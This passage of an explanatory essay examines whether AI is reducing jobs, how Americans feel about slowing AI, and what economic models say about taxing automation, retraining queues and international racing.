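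The next few years should help distinguish between these explanations. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, saw growing evidence that the American labour market was regaining momentum. If office hiring recovers along with other hiring, interest rates and the pandemic were probably the main causes. If it stays low while other hiring recovers, AI becomes a more likely cause.

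### If AI could do nearly all work

Even if AI had eliminated no jobs by 2026, that would not show that it never will, because the research covers a period when machines could do some tasks well and many others badly or not at all. At a March 2026 event, Peter Orszag of the investment bank Lazard accepted that AI had not affected the labour market much so far but bet that its effect would grow over the next five years (The Hamilton Project, *Event recap—AI + work*, 2026).

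The task model gives one reason why past experience may be a poor guide. Each time people lose another tenth of all tasks, output has to rise by more to keep the average wage from falling:

| Share of tasks that people do | Rise in output needed to keep wages level |
|---|---|
| Falls from 80% to 70% | 14.3% |
| Falls from 50% to 40% | 25% |
| Falls from 20% to 10% | 100% |
| Falls from 10% to zero | No rise is enough |

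An economy could pass the first of these tests many times, with new tasks restoring labour's share of income in between, and still fail the last. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) describes a version of the model in which labour's share falls to zero once automation is complete, however much the machines produce.

The table does not prove that wages will collapse before then. Machines that did 90% of the work might well double output. The tasks left to people could also become more valuable, which the assumption of equal weights rules out. If machines could do everything in a hospital except one step that only nurses could do, the hospital could treat only as many patients as its nurses had time for, and would pay them well. But this protects only as many workers as the remaining tasks require, and only until machines can do those tasks too.

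Young Americans have so far had other jobs available to them. In the ADP sample, their employment gains in less exposed occupations nearly offset their losses in exposed ones, so their total employment fell by only about 2%. A graduate who could not find work as a programmer might have become an electrician. The usual answer to Wiener is that displaced workers can take other jobs, and he had not shown that they would face machines in all of them. That answer fails if AI and robots can do the other jobs as cheaply.

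Researchers would also find such a change harder to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues detect the effect of AI by comparing employment in more and less exposed occupations. If AI could do nearly everything, there would be no unexposed occupations left, and the gap between the groups could shrink to zero while employment fell in every occupation.

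## Do people who fear losing work to AI want it slowed?

Many people who fear losing work to AI want it slowed, but so do many who think their own jobs are safe. In the United States, far more people fear that AI will take jobs than have lost jobs to it, and large majorities also want AI companies to slow down. It is harder to tell whether the fear of job losses makes people want a slowdown, because they have other reasons to want one, and workers who fear for their jobs often ask for something other than a slowdown.

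### How many people think AI is moving too fast?

In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 American adults about the speed of AI development in the United States. 64% thought it was too fast and 8% too slow (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans. In February, 63% had told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, although Pew also let people say they were not sure (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

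A person can think AI is moving too fast without wanting anyone to do anything about it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, asked what American AI companies should do and offered four answers. Of the respondents, 47% thought companies should slow down, and 30% thought they should stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. That month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that people preferred slowing AI to stopping it, and that worry about jobs was widespread.

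Pollsters usually ask whether people would accept slower AI development in return for safety. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, found 80% in favour of keeping rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for restraint, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe. Someone who worried only about jobs might answer either way, since a safe system could still put people out of work.

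The wording also affects how negative people seem about AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys, leaving out polls that anyone can sign up for. In June, Pew gave 3,488 people the option of saying they were equally concerned and excited about AI, and 37% chose it. Another 9% were more excited than concerned, and 52% were more concerned than excited. In March, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 people whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34% said more good while 55% said more harm. All five surveys had more negative answers than positive ones, but a writer could cite a good survey to show either that hardly any Americans like AI or that a third of them do.

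People in many other countries are more cheerful about AI than Americans are. Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults online in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026. According to Malay Mail (2026), AI products and services excited 83% of people in China, 51% on average across all the countries and 33% in the United States. In Malaysia, 84% thought AI was likely to change how they did their jobs within five years, compared with an average of 62%, yet 70% were excited about it. Evidently, people can expect AI to change their jobs without expecting to lose them. Many people are also both nervous and excited about AI. Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) reports that people under 35 were the most likely to feel each of these emotions.

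### My job or other people's?

Far more Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than fear losing their own to it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025, but only 30% feared it would make their own jobs obsolete, up from 21% (Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026)). In a Bentley University and Gallup survey, nearly eight in ten expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade (Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*).

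In Quinnipiac's September poll, 77% wanted AI companies to slow down or stop. A rough comparison with the figures above suggests that people who feared for their own jobs could make up at most 30 of those 77 points. Most people who want AI slowed must therefore have another reason, though they may be worried about other people's jobs.

Worry about jobs in general is common enough to explain much more of the support for slowing AI, but the totals can't show that it does. If 70% of people expect fewer jobs and 77% want AI slowed or stopped, at least 47% must hold both views. But about 54% (70% of 77%) would hold both if the views were unrelated, so a large overlap alone is not evidence of a connection.

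There are many other reasons to want AI slowed. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

Some people have several of these fears at once. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was losing jobs, including his own. He could picture driverless trucks running the interstate day and night. But he also brought up *The Terminator*, in which machines try to wipe out humanity, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In the same poll, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely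 important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, so these answers don't show which fear matters more to people.

The best evidence of a connection comes from a survey in Spain before ChatGPT. Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, asked workers how they felt about new technology at work and what they wanted the government to do. Most thought its effects were good, and few wanted to slow it down. But the worried minority were more likely to want it slowed, and an experiment within the survey supported the same link. Workers at greater risk wanted hardly any more compensation than others.

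This is surprising, because political scientists have usually assumed that people who fear losing their jobs want better insurance, such as higher unemployment benefits. The University of St. Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) calls this assumption the "risk-insurance model". But unemployment benefits usually replace only part of a worker's wages for a limited time, and they can't replace the pride of being good at the job. A worker who cares about more than the money might sensibly prefer to keep the job, and so want AI slowed.

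The Spanish workers were mostly optimistic about technology in general, while most Americans now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. The link between worrying about job loss and wanting AI slowed may therefore be weaker or stronger among Americans.

### What happens when researchers tell people about the risk?

Even a strong correlation between fearing job loss to machines and wanting the government to slow them down might mislead, because some people are gloomy about most things and would report both. To check for this, researchers can tell a randomly chosen group of people about automation and compare their answers with everyone else's.

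Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, ran three such experiments and found that people who learned about workplace automation did not become less hostile to globalisation or more supportive of policies to prepare workers for automation (Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019)). The information did correct their beliefs about the threat to American jobs. But even after seeing evidence that machines threatened jobs much more than foreigners did, they kept their views on immigration and trade (Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019)).

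*Misattributed blame* offers a possible explanation: people whose jobs are at risk from machines often blame globalisation, and then demand policies that do little to help them. If so, some workers losing out to AI may ask for tariffs, and a survey about AI policy would miss them.

Marta Golin and Christopher Rauh found that fear of automation made American workers want higher taxes and more redistribution, according to their own summary in Naked Capitalism, *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023). These workers planned to protect themselves by joining a union, not by learning new skills or changing occupation. By contrast, *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) cites an experiment by Philipp Lergetporer and colleagues in which workers had underestimated how easily machines could do their jobs and changed their training plans once they knew.

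Part of the disagreement may come from what people already believed. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) told Americans and Germans what research suggested about how automation affects jobs. The information reassured them on the whole, but it changed the policies they wanted in opposite directions, depending on what they had expected.

Opposite changes can cancel out in an average. Suppose half the people in a survey expect mass unemployment, the other half expect no trouble, and everyone reads a moderate forecast. It reassures the first group, whose support for higher benefits falls by six points, and alarms the second, whose support rises by six. The average effect is zero, although the forecast influenced everyone. Similar changes could have cancelled out in Zhang's results.

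Using AI affects people differently from reading about it. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024) ran an experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults, some of whom used generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Those who used it did not feel more at risk. They liked the technology more and were less inclined to limit it, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policy, perhaps because they thought other workers would be less fortunate.

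A survey of about 1,000 people can easily miss a small effect. If researchers split them into two equal groups and about half of each group says yes to a question, the groups must differ by about six percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The British experiment could therefore have missed a small rise in people's fear of losing their jobs.

Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become a more polarising political issue. For a sample of that size, the same calculation gives about two points. The researchers found that people knew little about AI and automation, were widely pessimistic about the effects on jobs, and wanted the government to act. They also recorded whether people signed real petitions on Change.org, which takes a little more commitment than answering a survey question.

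Most of these researchers asked about taxes, benefits, training or trade. Only the Spanish and British studies clearly measured support for slowing or limiting the technology itself. The Spanish workers who worried about technology wanted it slowed, while the British adults who tried the technology became less worried and less keen on limits. Both results could be correct, in which case the demand for restraint may depend on whether people first encounter AI as a helpful tool or as a rival.

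### What workers have demanded

Workers who went on strike over AI have mostly asked for a say in how employers use it. The best-known case is the strike by the Writers Guild of America, which represents about 11,500 film and television writers, from May to September 2023. Pay and staffing were also in dispute. The studios at first rejected the guild's proposals on AI and offered annual meetings to discuss technology. The contract that ended the strike had these main terms on AI:

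- Text produced by AI does not count as a writer's work or as source material, so a studio cannot use it to reduce a writer's credit.
- A studio cannot make a writer use AI, but a writer may choose to use it if the studio agrees.
- A studio must tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI.

The screenwriters did not try to ban AI, and their contract left studios free to keep experimenting with it. The Nottinghamshire knitters of 1812 had similarly threatened particular frames and employers. In both disputes, workers expected the machines to stay and wanted social control over them. The screenwriters' contract protects their credit and working conditions but doesn't oblige studios to hire as many writers as before.

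Video game actors went on strike over AI in 2024. The agreement they reached the following year also regulated how AI is used, by requiring companies to get actors' consent before making digital copies of their performances.

Transport unions have been more willing to keep machines out altogether. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts stopped work for three days in October 2024, and automation was one of the main issues. The Teamsters, which represents many truck drivers, backed bills in California to require a trained person in every heavy driverless truck. The governor vetoed them in 2023 and 2024.

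The difference may come from how much of the job the machine can take. A writer can bargain over what happens to an AI draft because the studio still wants a writer to improve it. A driver has nothing comparable to bargain over if the truck can drive itself, so his union has a stronger reason to ask for restraint. Writers may start to demand restraint too if AI learns to write scripts that need no improving.

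Votes against data centres are much weaker evidence of what workers want. In November 2026, Americans voted against them in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted. But opponents mainly complained about electricity bills, water and pollution, and might have objected just as strongly to a steelworks that used as much power.

### Are experts guarding their jobs?

Turing expected intellectuals to oppose thinking machines out of fear for their jobs, and to hide that fear behind obscure excuses. Programmers are a good test of this because they write the instructions, which makes them the group closest to what he called "masters". In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, 84% were using AI tools or planned to, although more of them distrusted the tools' accuracy than trusted it.

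Programmers could, however, adopt AI quickly and still wish that nobody had invented it. In *Erewhon*, people who neglect the best machines fall behind those who use them, and a programmer whose colleagues all use AI faces the same risk.

Workers in other occupations don't reject AI wholesale either. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Stanford researchers asked people about the individual tasks in their jobs. Many were happy to hand over tasks that kept them from more valuable work. They resisted when they thought AI would remove the human touch, reduce their creative control, or give them less say in decisions.

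Turing might have called these objections gibberish, and some probably are excuses, since "the human touch" is vague and hard to test. But a person who wanted to keep the whole job mysterious would be unlikely to volunteer parts of it for automation. Wanting to make your own decisions is also a clear reason, even if an employer doesn't want to pay for it.

Radiologists behave a little more as Turing predicted. *Beliefs about Bots* cites a 2023 study by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, in which radiologists gave too little weight to an AI system's predictions. They might have been protecting their standing. But they also treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew, a mistake that can make a doctor rely on AI too much. If the doctor and the system both noticed the same shadow on an X-ray, the system's agreement adds less than a second opinion based on different evidence would.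 An expert simply defending the profession would be unlikely to make both mistakes. The radiologists may just have been bad at combining two sources of evidence, as most people are.

Experts can also protect themselves by not sharing what they know. *Labor as Capital* describes an online experiment with 1,039 employed Americans, some of whom watched a short video about how employers can use data from employees' work to train AI. The researchers then use a mathematical model to argue that it is rational for workers to withhold knowledge that an employer can use to replace them.

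The model also implies that giving each worker ownership of their own data may not help. Suppose ten clerks know the same procedure, and an employer who gets a record of it from any one of them can automate all ten jobs. Each clerk would then lose $30,000. A clerk who refuses to sell will lose the money anyway if a colleague sells, so the clerks undercut one another and the price falls towards zero. If they own the record together, they can refuse any offer below $300,000. The researchers therefore favour collective ownership, which resembles the plan Wiener offered Reuther in 1949.

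Turing had no sympathy for masters who guarded their secrets. The ten clerks, however, want to be paid for what they are giving up. They understand what machines can do, and they need not be hostile to the machine itself.

### Can a self-interested fear be justified?

Employers and AI researchers have often dismissed the fear of redundancy by pointing to the motives of the people who have it. How much those motives matter depends on what those people claim.

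Theusch says that driverless trucks may take his job. The harm he fears is to himself, so it makes no sense to object that he is thinking of himself. He could still be wrong about how soon the trucks will arrive, but only evidence about the trucks can show that.

A radiologist who says that a machine misses tumours has a reason to exaggerate, so hospitals should check the claim against patients' results. But radiologists also know more about tumours than most people do, and the check may show that the radiologist is right, as it would have for the Yorkshire croppers.

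A worker who says that society should slow AI down is asking other people to wait for whatever benefits it brings, so the worker needs to give them a reason they can share. The worker's job counts, but so does the health of a patient waiting for a new drug.

AI companies have interests too, and in the September Quinnipiac poll 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Some of those leaders have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, as Ortutay and Sanders report. They could be trying to hold back their rivals, but leaders who oppose a slowdown could also have a selfish motive, which is to sell more AI. If a selfish motive were enough to refute an argument, the arguments for and against a slowdown would both fail.

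## Is job loss a good reason to slow AI development?

Job loss can be a good reason to slow the spread of AI through workplaces, but it is a much weaker reason to slow AI research. People who lose their jobs need time to find new ones, so it matters how quickly the old jobs disappear. A government can give them that time by taxing or limiting the use of AI at work, without delaying research that might also lead to new medicines.

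Job loss could justify slowing AI development even if there will eventually be enough jobs for everyone. Supporters of this argument need to show only that people adjust slowly, that some never recover, or that workers lose bargaining power as machines replace them.

### Ten million jobs

Suppose AI eliminates ten million jobs and each person who loses one takes a year and a half to find another. If the jobs disappear over five years, two million people lose theirs each year, and about three million are out of work at any one time. If they disappear over twenty years, half a million lose theirs each year, and 750,000 are out of work at any one time.

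The slower transition looks much better in the unemployment figures, but it saves nobody any time. In both cases ten million people each spend a year and a half looking for work, which adds up to 15 million years. Slowing down therefore helps only if it changes what happens to individual workers, and it could do this in two main ways:

- It could reduce crowding. Three million people looking for work at once may compete for the same vacancies and training places. If this lengthens the average search to two and a half years, the fast transition costs 25 million years of work, and five million people are out of work at a time.
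- It could give people notice. Some could retrain before their jobs disappeared, and others could retire. If careers last forty years and the ten million workers are spread evenly across all ages, 1.25 million of them will retire within five years anyway, and five million within twenty. At best, the slower transition would avoid half of the dismissals.

Employers who rely on retirement to cut jobs also have to stop hiring, which shifts the loss to young people. This already seems to be happening in some American offices. A student who can choose another career usually loses less than a clerk dismissed at fifty, but only if the student learns early enough which careers to avoid.

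### A queue for retraining

*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models how crowding in retraining affects displaced workers. In the model, AI eventually takes over 35% of the work people do, whether adoption takes 14.6 years or 4.4 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its final level. Displaced workers have to go through a retraining system whose limited instructors, places and advisers can return at most about 2.6% of the workforce to jobs each year. If too many people arrive at once, everyone waits longer, and some give up and leave the labour force for good, for instance by retiring early or claiming disability benefits.

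In the slow transition, 8% of displaced workers leave for good. In the fast one, 26% do.

The queue also gives employers a reason to automate too early. At the peak of the slow transition, each extra displaced worker costs the others in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, mostly because they wait longer. The employer who dismissed the worker pays none of this. Five years after the peak, the cost is 0.46 years, partly because the queue is shorter and partly because the calculation gives less weight to later losses.

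A fast transition also makes the economy more productive sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that the faster path does more good than harm if AI eventually raises labour productivity by at least another 7.2%, or 12% if the free time of people who stop working is given no value. Three outside estimates of the gain are 1.4%, 4.1% and 9.4%. Only the highest is above 7.2%, and none reaches 12%.

These results depend heavily on the capacity of the retraining system, which nobody has measured. If it can handle twice as many people, the productivity gain needed falls from 7.2% to 3.4%. Expanding training might therefore be a better remedy than slowing AI, if governments could do it in time. The estimates of AI's benefits are also uncertain, because AI has become much more capable since economists made some of them. More capable AI could bring larger gains, but it could also replace more people. If it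 automates 45% of work, the gain needed rises to 9.9%.

### Losing the power to bargain

A strike works because the employer loses money while nobody is working. If a machine can do the strikers' jobs, the employer loses little and has less reason to negotiate. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that workers then lose political power as well as wages. A fully automated economy could still share its income widely, but the people receiving it would depend on whoever controlled the machines and could do little if the payments stopped. He calls this the Turing Trap, after Turing's proposal to test machines by how well they imitate people.

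Slowing AI development helps less with this problem than with crowding. If AI eventually replaces most workers, they will lose their bargaining power whether it takes five years or twenty. Extra time helps only if workers use it to obtain something lasting while they can still strike for it, such as shares in the companies that own the machines or a legal right to part of the income.

Slowing AI development gives workers more time to bargain, but they might not use it, because slower job losses may make the need less obvious to them. Three million people out of work are more likely to bring down a government than 750,000. The scholar in Butler's *Erewhon* expected the machines to win because the change would be too gradual to provoke a revolt, and some researchers now have a similar worry about gradual disempowerment.

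### Taxing the steam shovel

Several economists have calculated how much a government should slow automation by taxing it. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) studied the automation of routine American jobs, such as data entry, from 1985. In their model, automation raises everyone's wages in the long run, but only about 2.7% of workers in the affected jobs move to other work each year. The government cannot target compensation at these workers because its benefits and income taxes do not distinguish them from anyone else.

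On these assumptions, the affected workers' incomes fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000 and did not recover until about 2025. Lehr and Restrepo calculated that the government should have taxed the machines at 7.5% to 10% for the first ten years and then phased the tax out. But they found no benefit from slower technological progress, even without a tax on the machines.

Wiener's steam shovel helps explain the difference between taxing machines and slowing research. In the earlier example, a shovel that cost $100 a day moved earth for 20 cents a yard, which limited a man digging by hand to $2 a day. A 10% tax raises the cost of the shovel to $110 a day, or 22 cents a yard, so the man can charge $2.20. He could charge the same if slower research had left the world with a worse shovel that cost 22 cents a yard to run. But the government can give the $10 a day it collects from the taxed shovel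 back to the public, while the extra money for the worse shovel is spent on fuel and repairs.

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, consider lasting inequality rather than temporary disruption. They assume that a government can tax high incomes more than low ones but can't set different rates for different occupations. A tax on robots can then help by raising the wages of people who compete with them. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, reports that they used evidence on American industrial robots to put the best tax at between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. The best tax might fall as robots became more common, because each additional robot would affect wages less. In a working-paper version, Costinot and Werning concluded that technological progress was "always welcome".

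*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) makes a stronger case for slowing down. In its model, displaced workers will earn decent wages again but cannot borrow against them in the meantime. Suppose a clerk loses her job and needs three years to qualify for a new one. A bank will not lend to her against a salary she doesn't have yet, so she may have to sell her house. If her employer had waited a few years to automate, it would have lost a modest amount of profit, and she would have had time to save. Employers ignore how much a delay would help workers, so they automate too quickly even by the standard of economic efficiency. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that taxing automation to slow it would improve welfare by 4%, and that there would still be important gains even if the government provided generous social insurance. They would end the tax after about forty years, once the displaced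 workers had found other jobs or retired.

Each of these results depends on the government lacking a better tool. If it could identify displaced workers and pay or lend them enough, it would have much less reason to tax the machines. But identifying them is hard, especially when the person harmed is a graduate nobody hired.

It is also unclear how well the figures apply to AI, because they come from industrial robots and earlier office technology, which spread over decades. If AI spreads faster, a larger tax might be justified for a while, but AI is harder to tax. A robot is easy to count, whereas the same chatbot subscription might replace one lawyer's assistant and help another lawyer take on more clients.

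### Slowing use or slowing research?

These models support slowing the use of machines much more than slowing the research that produces them. Research affects jobs only after employers start using the results, and the same research can have uses that eliminate few jobs, such as helping a hospital find a new drug.

Slowing AI research may be easier to enforce than restricting how AI is used. Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, while millions of employers can use them, often without anyone outside noticing. Many Danish workers, for instance, used chatbots without encouragement from their employers. A government that could not control how people used AI might decide to delay new models and accept the loss of their other benefits.

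AI companies could also slow the use of their products, without slowing research, by charging more. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, calculate that a company mainly concerned with stability in the labour market should at first charge more than the profit-maximising price, especially if its AI might replace people on low incomes. A company that gave more weight to overall welfare should charge less than the profit-maximising price, since cheaper AI would make the economy more efficient. Competition limits how far any one company can raise its prices, because customers can buy from a rival.

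Job loss would be a better reason to slow research if a new model could do nearly all work as soon as it appeared. Displaced workers would then have few other jobs to move to, and a tax of a few per cent would hardly delay automation by employers who could save most of their wage bill.

### Can firms automate too much for their own good?

Two theoretical papers from 2026 suggest that firms might automate so much that they harm their own profits. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), this happens because workers are also customers.

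Suppose ten firms sell to the same workers. Replacing a worker with AI saves a firm $20,000 a year, but the worker then spends $30,000 less on the ten firms' products. The loss is shared equally, so the firm that replaced her loses only $3,000 in sales and gains $17,000 overall. The other nine lose $27,000 between them. Each firm gains by replacing workers whatever the others do, but if they all do it, each loses $10,000 for every worker it replaces.

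Even firms that see this coming cannot stop it by promising to hold back, because each would gain by breaking its promise. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income would not help with this problem, since it raises everyone's income without making automation less profitable. A tax on each automated job equal to the harm done to other firms would help. In the example, the tax would be $27,000, which turns the firm's gain of $17,000 into a loss of $10,000.

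But the firm's owners may spend or invest the $20,000 it saves, or the firm may cut its prices and leave customers with more to spend elsewhere. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that owners spend much less than workers on the products in question and that other demand does not make up the difference. The automation commission of 1966 proposed that the government respond to such a shortage of demand by cutting taxes or spending more. The trap is therefore most plausible when a government cannot or will not do this.

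*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It models local service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that can either keep a team of specialists or buy AI by usage from a supplier elsewhere. A firm that keeps its team can charge more for better work but must pay salaries even when business is slow. The teams' spending keeps all of them busy as long as most firms keep their teams. If most firms replace them, the local market shrinks until no firm can afford to rebuild its team alone.

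Both situations can sustain themselves, but every firm earns more when firms keep their teams. A government could therefore make automated firms pay those that kept their teams, and end the payments once the teams had been rebuilt. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas' model, by contrast, a temporary measure would fail because firms would start replacing workers again as soon as it ended.

Nobody has shown which model fits real firms better, or whether either effect is large. In both models, a government could have reason to restrain automation even if it cared only about profits. But the restraint would again apply to the use of AI, since the modeled firms already have the technology and are deciding which workers to keep.

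### Steering

Some economists would prefer to change what AI does. Brynjolfsson thinks technologists, managers and governments are too keen on machines that imitate people, when machines that help people do new things would be more valuable. He imagines the mythical inventor Daedalus automating every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and all the pots, tunics and horse-drawn carts they wanted, but their medicine would still have been incense and chanting.

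*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) compares two imaginary tools for maintaining aircraft, both of which might keep planes flying. One gives such detailed instructions that anybody with a screwdriver can follow them, so airlines no longer need trained mechanics. The other suggests tests and repairs to trained mechanics, which makes their training more valuable because they can solve harder problems than before.

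Acemoglu and colleagues think firms underinvest in the second kind of tool. A manager may prefer the first because it weakens the mechanics' bargaining position, even if it is less productive overall. AI companies, meanwhile, are trying to build machines that can do everything people can. Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine remedies, including public investment in AI for health care and education, legal protection against the taking of workers' expertise, and more say for workers in how employers use AI.

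The economist Joshua Gans objects that he doesn't know what "pro-worker AI" is, and doubts that anyone can tell from the paper about it. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, adds in *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) that technology's effects on jobs are too unpredictable for a government to plan.

Acemoglu and colleagues give some examples that support these critics. They describe an app that helps cleaners with disabilities do their jobs, and guess that its technology differs little from that of the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They also admit that a tool for electricians could help beginners compete with experienced workers. A government would struggle to subsidise good tools and discourage bad ones if the same tool could be either.

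One of their proposals avoids this difficulty by having governments tax the hiring and training of workers more like the purchase of equipment and software. Suppose a worker costs $100 before a 25% tax, and a machine costs $110 before a 5% tax. The employer pays $125 for the worker or $115.50 for the machine, and so chooses the machine even though it uses more resources. Equal tax rates would correct this without anyone having to decide which AI was good for workers.

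Steering AI toward assisting workers also depends on people having something to add. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that AI makes too many mistakes to work alone in many jobs, and they doubt that machines able to do everything are close. If they are wrong, an AI tool built to assist mechanics could replace them after a few updates, and steering would have delayed their job losses only briefly.

### What campaigners have asked for

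Most public calls to stop or pause AI mention jobs, but their authors usually give more weight to other dangers.

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. His main fear was that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines might copy themselves out of control. He was also disturbed to find some merit in a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who had predicted that machines would make most people "superfluous". Joy called for "relinquishment", or giving up research that was too dangerous, but he did not judge danger by whether a technology would make people superfluous.

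Jobs were one of several concerns in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter. Its signatories wanted well-funded institutions to deal with economic disruption, but the six-month pause they asked for would do little by itself for displaced workers. If the pause stretched the five-year transition in the earlier example to five and a half years, about 2.7 million people would be out of work at any one time instead of three million. If it only postponed the start of the transition, three million people would still be out of work at any one time, starting half a year later.

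The superintelligence statement of October 2025 gives redundancy more prominence. Its introduction lists "human economic obsolescence" first among the concerns, ahead of losses of freedom and possible extinction. The conditions for lifting the proposed ban do not mention jobs, but one requires public support, which people who feared for their work could withhold even after scientists had agreed that the machines were safe.

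In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building new AI data centres until the United States had safeguards for workers as well as for safety. This would be a blunt way to protect jobs, because companies use data centres both to train new models and to run existing ones. A shortage would slow medical research along with office automation, and employers could keep replacing people with the AI they already had. The moratorium makes more sense as a bargaining tool, because companies that wanted to build would have a reason to support the safeguards.

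### What would a delay cost?

People who oppose slowing AI point out that a delay also has victims, although they are harder to identify than people who have lost their jobs. Suppose AI research would produce a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year. Delaying it by five years would result in 500,000 more deaths. It is difficult to justify those deaths to keep unemployment lower, particularly when a government could pay the unemployed.

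This is a strong objection to slowing all AI research. It is a much weaker objection to slowing the automation of, say, insurance claims, because the treatment does not depend on how many claims clerks have jobs. Customers would pay slightly more for insurance, but a government can reasonably ask that of them for a few years so that the clerks have time to find other work.

People displaced by AI can also benefit from it. The founders of Mechanize, a company set up in 2025 to automate all work, argue that full automation would make everyone so much richer that we should want it sooner. They point out that people can live on investments and government payments as well as wages. That is possible, but it leaves open Ricardo's question of who would own the machines. Someone with no investments would need the government payments to start before their wages stopped.

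### Is full automation inevitable?

Mechanize's founders also argue that society has little choice about full automation. In a 2025 essay, "The future of AI is already written", they note that separate inventors have often made the same discovery at about the same time, and that societies with no contact developed many of the same technologies. They infer that inventions appear when the conditions are right, whoever makes them. They conclude that somebody will achieve full automation because it would be enormously valuable, and that the only choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do it.

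Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that stopping one inventor rarely prevents an invention, but much weaker evidence that a society must use the invention everywhere as soon as possible. Many countries know how to build nuclear power stations, and some have chosen not to. A defender of Mechanize could reply that those countries had other sources of electricity, whereas a country without AI would have nothing comparable. But a country might only need to adopt AI more slowly to protect its workers, rather than do without it forever.

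One can argue for gradual change even if Mechanize is right about how far automation will eventually go. In Levy Yeyati's model, fast and slow transitions end with the same amount of automation, but the fast one drives far more displaced workers out of the labour force permanently. Mechanize's founders urge people to hasten automation, so they accept that its speed is partly a matter of choice.

### What if rivals do not slow down?

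A country that slows down may fall behind one that does not, a worry that Americans already had about the Soviet Union in 1960. Whether this is a good reason to race depends on what each side stands to gain and lose. In the following table, which uses invented scores, the first number in each pair is how well country A does and the second is how well country B does:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
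| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So they both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing down. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one facing the ten firms, except that the countries have no government above them that can tax them both.

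Verification can change the result if the race goes on for years. Suppose the scores are for one year, and each country agrees to slow down for as long as the other does. Over ten years, a country that keeps the agreement gets 30. If it cheats from the start and its rival finds out after a year and starts racing too, it gets 4 in the first year and 1 in each of the other nine, or 13. But if the rival takes eight years to find out, the cheat gets 34. Verification must therefore be quick, and the agreement should have no fixed end date, because both sides would be tempted to cheat just before it ended. The agreement would also fail if a single year's lead gave one country a permanent advantage. Joy thought that verifying relinquishment would be difficult but possible, and suggested learning from the treaty on biological weapons.

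A shared danger changes the scores themselves. Suppose that if either country races, it may create a machine that nobody can control, and that this risk costs both countries 3 points. If the risk is the same whether one country races or both do, the table becomes:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | −3, 1 |
| **A races** | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

Now A does better to slow down if B does, because 3 is more than 1, but it still does better to race if B races, because −2 is more than −3. Each country only needs to be confident that the other will slow down, much as Banerjee and Wang's law offices need to be confident that others will keep their teams. If a second racer added another 3 points of risk, each country would get −5 if both raced, and A would do better to slow down even if B raced.

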